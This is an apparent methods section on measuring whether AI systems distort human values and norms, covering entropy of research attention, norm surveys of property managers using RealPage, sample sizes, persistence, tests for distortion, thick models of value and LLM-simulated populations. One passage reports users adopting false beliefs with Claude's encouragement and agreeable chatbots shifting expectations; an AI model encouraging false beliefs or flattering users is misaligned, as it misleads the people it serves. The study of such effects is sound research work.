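The method needs cases in which risk and hardship vary separately. If the defendants who seem riskiest also have the most to lose from detention, researchers cannot separate the weight judges give to risk from the weight they give to hardship, and both estimates will have very wide margins of error. Researchers can avoid this by inventing case files that combine high risk with low hardship and the reverse, though judges may decide more casually when their decisions won't send anyone to jail.

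### Measuring a loss of diversity

Some alleged distortions narrow the range of things people attend to. Shannon entropy measures how evenly attention is spread:

entropy = −sum of (share × log₂ of share)

Suppose a scientific field divides its papers equally among four questions. Each has a share of 0.25, and the logarithm of 0.25 to base 2 is −2, so the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. After an AI tool makes one question much easier to study, that question takes 70% of the papers and the others take 10% each. The entropy falls to 0.36 + 3 × 0.33, or about 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular questions that would have the same entropy. This number falls from 4 to about 2.6, although scientists still publish on all four questions.

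Entropy doesn't depend on which question has the largest share. If the field moved from 70% on one question to 70% on another, the entropy would stay at 1.36, even though the field's priorities had changed substantially. Researchers should therefore report each question's share as well.

The result also depends on how the papers are categorized. If a librarian responds to the growth of the popular question by splitting it into two categories, each with 35% of the papers, the entropy after the change is 2.06 bits, and diversity appears to have risen slightly from the original 2. Applying the same split to the earlier papers gives 2.25 bits before the change, so the comparison again shows a decline.

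Even a correct figure measures papers, not values. To measure values, researchers could ask scientists how they would rank the four questions by importance if all four cost the same to study. If the rankings vary as much as before, the tool has changed research costs but not values. If the rankings have converged on the popular question, as the papers have, the scientists' values may have changed to match their work.

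### Measuring norms

To measure norms, researchers have to ask what people expect of one another. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) provides questions for this, using child marriage as its example. It distinguishes what people do, their practical reasons for doing it, what they expect others to do (empirical expectations), what they think is right (personal normative beliefs), and what they believe others think is right (normative expectations). *Determinants of hand hygiene compliance among nurses in US hospitals* later adapted Bicchieri's questions to a professional norm.

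To find out whether property managers who use RealPage's software have formed a norm of following its recommendations, a survey could ask:

| What to measure | Question to a property manager |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | How many of the last 20 recommended rents did you accept? |
| Practical reasons | What do you gain or lose when you reject one? |
| Empirical expectation | Out of 100 managers in this city, how many accept most recommendations? |
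| Personal normative belief | Should a manager accept most recommendations? |
| Normative expectation | Out of 100 managers in this city, how many think a manager should? |

If managers accept the rents only because rejecting them takes too long, they are responding to an incentive. If they accept them because they personally believe it is right, they are following a moral rule. If they accept them because others do, Bicchieri and colleagues call it a descriptive norm, like driving on the same side of the road as everyone else. If they also believe that others think they should, it is a social norm. Managers can have several of these motives at once.

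Normative expectations matter most when following a rule means giving something up. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* explains that someone who expects everyone else to make a sacrifice for the group may be tempted to take advantage of them. Believing that others would disapprove of a breach and might punish it can prevent this.

Asking separately about personal beliefs and normative expectations can reveal pluralistic ignorance, in which a norm survives because people misjudge what others privately think. If 30% of managers thought they should accept most recommendations, but managers guessed on average that 80% thought so, publishing the true figure might weaken the norm. In an experiment that Bicchieri and colleagues describe, people had to divide $10 with a partner and could let a coin flip decide between an equal split and a selfish one. They guessed that 79% of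 the partners would consider the coin flip fair, but only 52% did.

People may not answer honestly, particularly while their industry is in court. One remedy is to have each respondent toss a coin in secret, say "yes" if it lands tails, and answer truthfully if it lands heads. Suppose managers are asked whether it is acceptable to tell a rival about planned rents, and 30% say "no". They must all have thrown heads, and roughly as many people with the same view threw tails, so about 60% of managers consider it unacceptable. Nobody can tell what any individual who said "yes" believes. Because half of the answers contain no information, the survey needs more people.

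Respondents may also guess carelessly about others' views. Bicchieri and colleagues recommend rewarding accurate guesses, and the reward could be small, although some studies have found that rewards make little difference. Researchers must also ask about the same judgment in both questions. If they ask managers whether sharing rents is "acceptable" but ask them to guess how many colleagues consider it "a duty", they can't check the guesses against the managers' own answers.

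These questions show which expectations go with which behaviour, but not which causes the other. A manager who always accepts the recommended rent may assume that everyone else does too. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the expectation and seeing whether behaviour changes. In another experiment, people read a true statement about what participants in an earlier session had done or approved of, then divided $10 with a partner who had no say. Those who came to expect fairness from others were more likely to share fairly themselves.

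Outside the laboratory, researchers can use short stories. Half of the managers might read about a colleague whose competitors all follow the software, and half about one whose competitors mostly ignore it. Each manager would then predict what the colleague will do. This method adds the assumption that people imagine what they would do in the character's place, which Bicchieri and colleagues consider likely.

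*Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* cautions that it overstates what laboratory games of this kind do to say they measure social norms. The games only relate beliefs about norms to choices. A study of AI's effects may only need to ask people the same questions every year and see whether their expectations change.

### How many people a study needs

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For two groups of equal size, a rule of thumb is:

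people per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. An effect of d = 0.4 requires 16/0.16, or 100 people in each group, while an effect of d = 0.05 requires 16/0.0025, or 6,400.

By this rule, the chatbot experiment with groups of 50 could reliably detect only effects of about 0.57 or more, which is larger than any it reported. But the experiment measured people beforehand, which makes a study more sensitive than the rule implies.

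An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 52% of it, but across millions of users even a shift that small could affect a norm. A study with 100 people per group would almost certainly miss it, so a result of "no significant effect" would be little evidence that there was no effect. Researchers should state the smallest effect that would matter and show that their study could have detected it.

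Studies that assign whole courts or towns need more people, because colleagues and neighbours resemble each other. The numbers grow by a factor of:

1 + (people per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

With 20 judges in each court and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.95, from 100 judges per group to 195, or about ten courts. Detecting an effect of d = 0.05 would take more judges than the county and all its neighbours have.

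### Testing persistence and spread

To find out whether a change lasts, researchers have to measure it at least twice after exposure to the AI system ends. Suppose an effect is 0.4 on the first day and 0.2 after a week. It might keep halving every week and soon disappear, or it might stay at 0.2. Researchers could tell which by measuring again after two weeks, when the effect would be 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

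However, a study big enough to detect the original effect may be too small to detect what remains of it later. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600 people per group, 16 times the 100 who were enough on the first day. If a small study no longer detects a shift, the shift may have shrunk rather than vanished.

Two other problems can make a change look more lasting than it is. Participants may remember their earlier answers, so researchers should use new cases each time. Those who return for later sessions may also be the ones who enjoyed the experience or were most affected by it. Researchers can check this by comparing the first-day results of those who returned and those who dropped out.

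To test whether a value distortion has spread, researchers have to include people who never used the system. For agreeable chatbots, that might mean asking users' friends who have never used one whether they still expect an apology after a quarrel. If only the users have changed, the effect is still limited to individuals.

### Four tests for distortion

Even a large and lasting change may be an improvement. Four tests help to show whether it is a distortion.

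**Awareness.** Researchers can ask the county's judges how they trade risk against hardship and compare the answers with their decisions. A judge who says that one point of hardship still offsets one point of risk, while her decisions imply one and a half, has not noticed the change. Asking whether she knows about the score isn't enough, because people can underestimate an influence they know about.

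Researchers also should not wait for people to show regret, because someone whose values have changed completely might not feel any. In *Who's in Charge?*, some users who sent personal messages that Claude had written regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement continued to hold them.

**Endorsement after disclosure.** Next, the researchers explain what happened and ask whether people accept it. But judges will answer using their new weights, and may also defend whatever they currently do. To reduce this defensiveness, the researchers can label the old and new patterns of detention A and B, ask which one the court should follow, and only then reveal which is current.

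To check whether the score itself led judges to approve of the new pattern, researchers can put the same question to judges in courts that never had the score. If 70% of the judges who use the score prefer the new pattern, but only 35% of the others do, the score may have produced the approval. If about 70% of both groups prefer it, the change looks more like a correction. Researchers should also ask defendants, victims and the public, and report each group's answers separately.

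**Reversibility.** The county could withdraw the score from some courts and see whether the old weights return. It should also check whether the courts are still able to go back, since they may no longer have staff who know how to assess a defendant without the score. But a change can be hard to undo without being a distortion. Societies that have come to reject slavery would not easily accept it again, and that is no reason to distrust the change. Reversibility is therefore more useful for judging how urgent a problem is than for judging whether one exists.

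One test of a value distortion is whether the people affected could have learned of the change and objected to it somewhere that had the power to order a remedy. ICE's 2017 edit fails the first part of this test, because the people detained after it could not have learned of the change. The county could do better if it published its detention rates every year and let defence lawyers challenge the score in court. The test is less useful for everyday norms because no tribunal hears objections to them, so even new slang and clothing fashions would fail.

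The tests can give conflicting results. If judges noticed the change and endorse it, defendants reject it, and a court is hearing their challenge, the county has an ordinary political dispute. The case for a distortion is strongest when nobody noticed the change, nobody had a way to object, and people with and without the score both reject the change once they are told about it.

### Thick models of value

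The endorsement test needs a way to distinguish a considered change of values from drift. Edelman and colleagues propose one as part of full-stack alignment, which aims to simultaneously align AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. They worry that information about what people value gets distorted as it passes between levels. For example, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement in a recommender system, daily active users in the company's reports, and quarterly revenue in the market.

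Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how designers represent values. Preferences rank options without recording why someone ranks them that way, so an addict's choices look like anyone else's. Written principles such as "be helpful" don't specify what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Edelman and colleagues therefore recommend "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should have. They compare these models to a grammar, which governs how people form sentences but not what they say.

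To help identify distortions, researchers could count a new value as an improvement only if, from the holder's own point of view, it corrects an error or omission in the old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to value respect for the listener, which explains when each should take priority. Similarly, a judge who starts giving more weight to risk should be able to say what she had overlooked, such as the fear of a victim who lives near the defendant. A judge whose values had merely drifted would have no such reason. But people are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so researchers would need to check whether judges who have never seen the risk score also find her reason persuasive.

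The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation. An LLM interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would focus on. Some people who at first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the method combines these judgments to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its outcome were fair, even if their own value did not win.

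That is an impressive level of acceptance on such a divisive subject, but a method can seem fair and still be inaccurate. A believer who values obedience to scripture in itself may find that the method has recorded a concern for mentors instead. The interview also encourages people to reconsider, so it captures their values after a conversation with an LLM. If chatbots shift reported values, a baseline collected this way would already contain part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Researchers could measure the size of that part by having human interviewers question a random half of the participants.

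Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". They also list as an open question how to tell whether an AI system gives real moral help or subtly manipulates its user. A test for distortion would have to resolve a similar question. Their proposal is a better format for recording values and reasons than a list of preferences, but researchers can't yet use it to detect distortions.

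### Signs of value drift in organisations

Few employers will run a randomised experiment on their staff, but they may still want to notice a change early. *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* (Bate and Lloyd, 2026) describes "value drift", a gradual shift in what seems normal or reasonable as people adapt their work to what AI makes easy. In one example, a manager avoids a hard conversation by having a chatbot write an employee's performance feedback, which has a smoother tone but makes it less clear what the manager thinks. In another, a policy team produces a polished justification that hides the real trade-offs. In a third, the owner of a one-person business comes to think good service means an instant reply instead of a careful one.

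Bate and Lloyd recommend that organisations regularly review decisions made with AI in areas such as hiring, ask whether the meaning of fairness or care is changing, and make clear who is responsible for the reasoning. Their opinion article has no data, so it doesn't show how often such drift occurs, but its examples are specific enough to test. An employer could mix old and new performance reviews, remove the dates, and ask readers what each employee has to improve and who decided it. If readers can answer these questions less often for the new reviews, accountability has declined.

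The business owner's case resembles Nguyen's application capture, although it doesn't involve a number. The owner would give the same answer as before if asked how important good service is, so survey researchers would have to ask for examples of good service and compare them over time.

Regular reviews can miss a gradual decline if each one only considers the change since the last. Suppose a company accepts any change of up to five points a year on some measure of how carefully staff check their decisions. If the measure falls by three points every year, the company will pass every review, but after ten years the measure will have fallen by 30 points. Reviews should therefore also compare current decisions with a fixed sample from before the company adopted AI.

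### Simulated populations

Because surveys and experiments are expensive, some researchers use LLMs to simulate people. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tests whether these simulated people keep their values. The researchers created about 1,200 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values. The personas then debated topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, and kept summaries of their earlier conversations. The researchers ran the simulation with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and had another LLM judge which values each persona expressed.

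Atif and colleagues measured drift from the values that a persona expressed in its first two conversations, so a persona that consistently expressed the wrong values counted as stable. The personas seemed very stable by this measure, with only 1.9% drifting with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini and 6.4% with Gemma under the stricter of two criteria. But many had expressed the wrong values from the start. By the strict criterion, only 44.2% matched their assigned values with GPT-4o, 44.6% with Gemini and 32.1% with Gemma.

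The simulated population therefore misrepresented the real one. In the survey data, 19.8% of the personas had moderate positions on both scales. By the end, the judge placed 13.0% in that group with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini and 6.6% with Gemma. The share with traditional and survival values rose from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%. A researcher who used these personas to predict how a new chatbot would affect a country's values would start with an inaccurate picture of those values.

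More detail about each person did not help. In a smaller test with 82 personas, the researchers removed age, religion, occupation and all other personal details, leaving only the assigned values, and the share that matched rose to 71% with GPT-4o and 68.3% with Gemini.

Some of the mismatch may come from the measurement. The assigned values are based on survey answers, while an LLM judge inferred the final values from conversations about wages, pensions and unemployment. Real people with moderate views might also sound preoccupied with security when they discuss such topics, but no real survey respondents took part in the same debates for comparison. The judge was also only moderately reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, it scored 0.41 against two human raters on 40 conversations. A second LLM that the researchers considered as a judge scored 0.10.

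The wording of a question can also affect the answer. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, nearly equivalent questions about family and got different answers depending on whether they used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". She recommends asking each question in several ways and averaging the results. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but researchers who use an LLM as a respondent or a judge should check.

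Simulated people are therefore poor evidence of how AI affects real people's values, but they can help researchers test their methods before a study begins. The county's researchers could simulate a few hundred judges, raise the weight on risk from 1.0 to 1.5 in half of them, and see whether their analysis detects the change. They could then repeat the test without changing any weights and count how often the analysis detects a change anyway.
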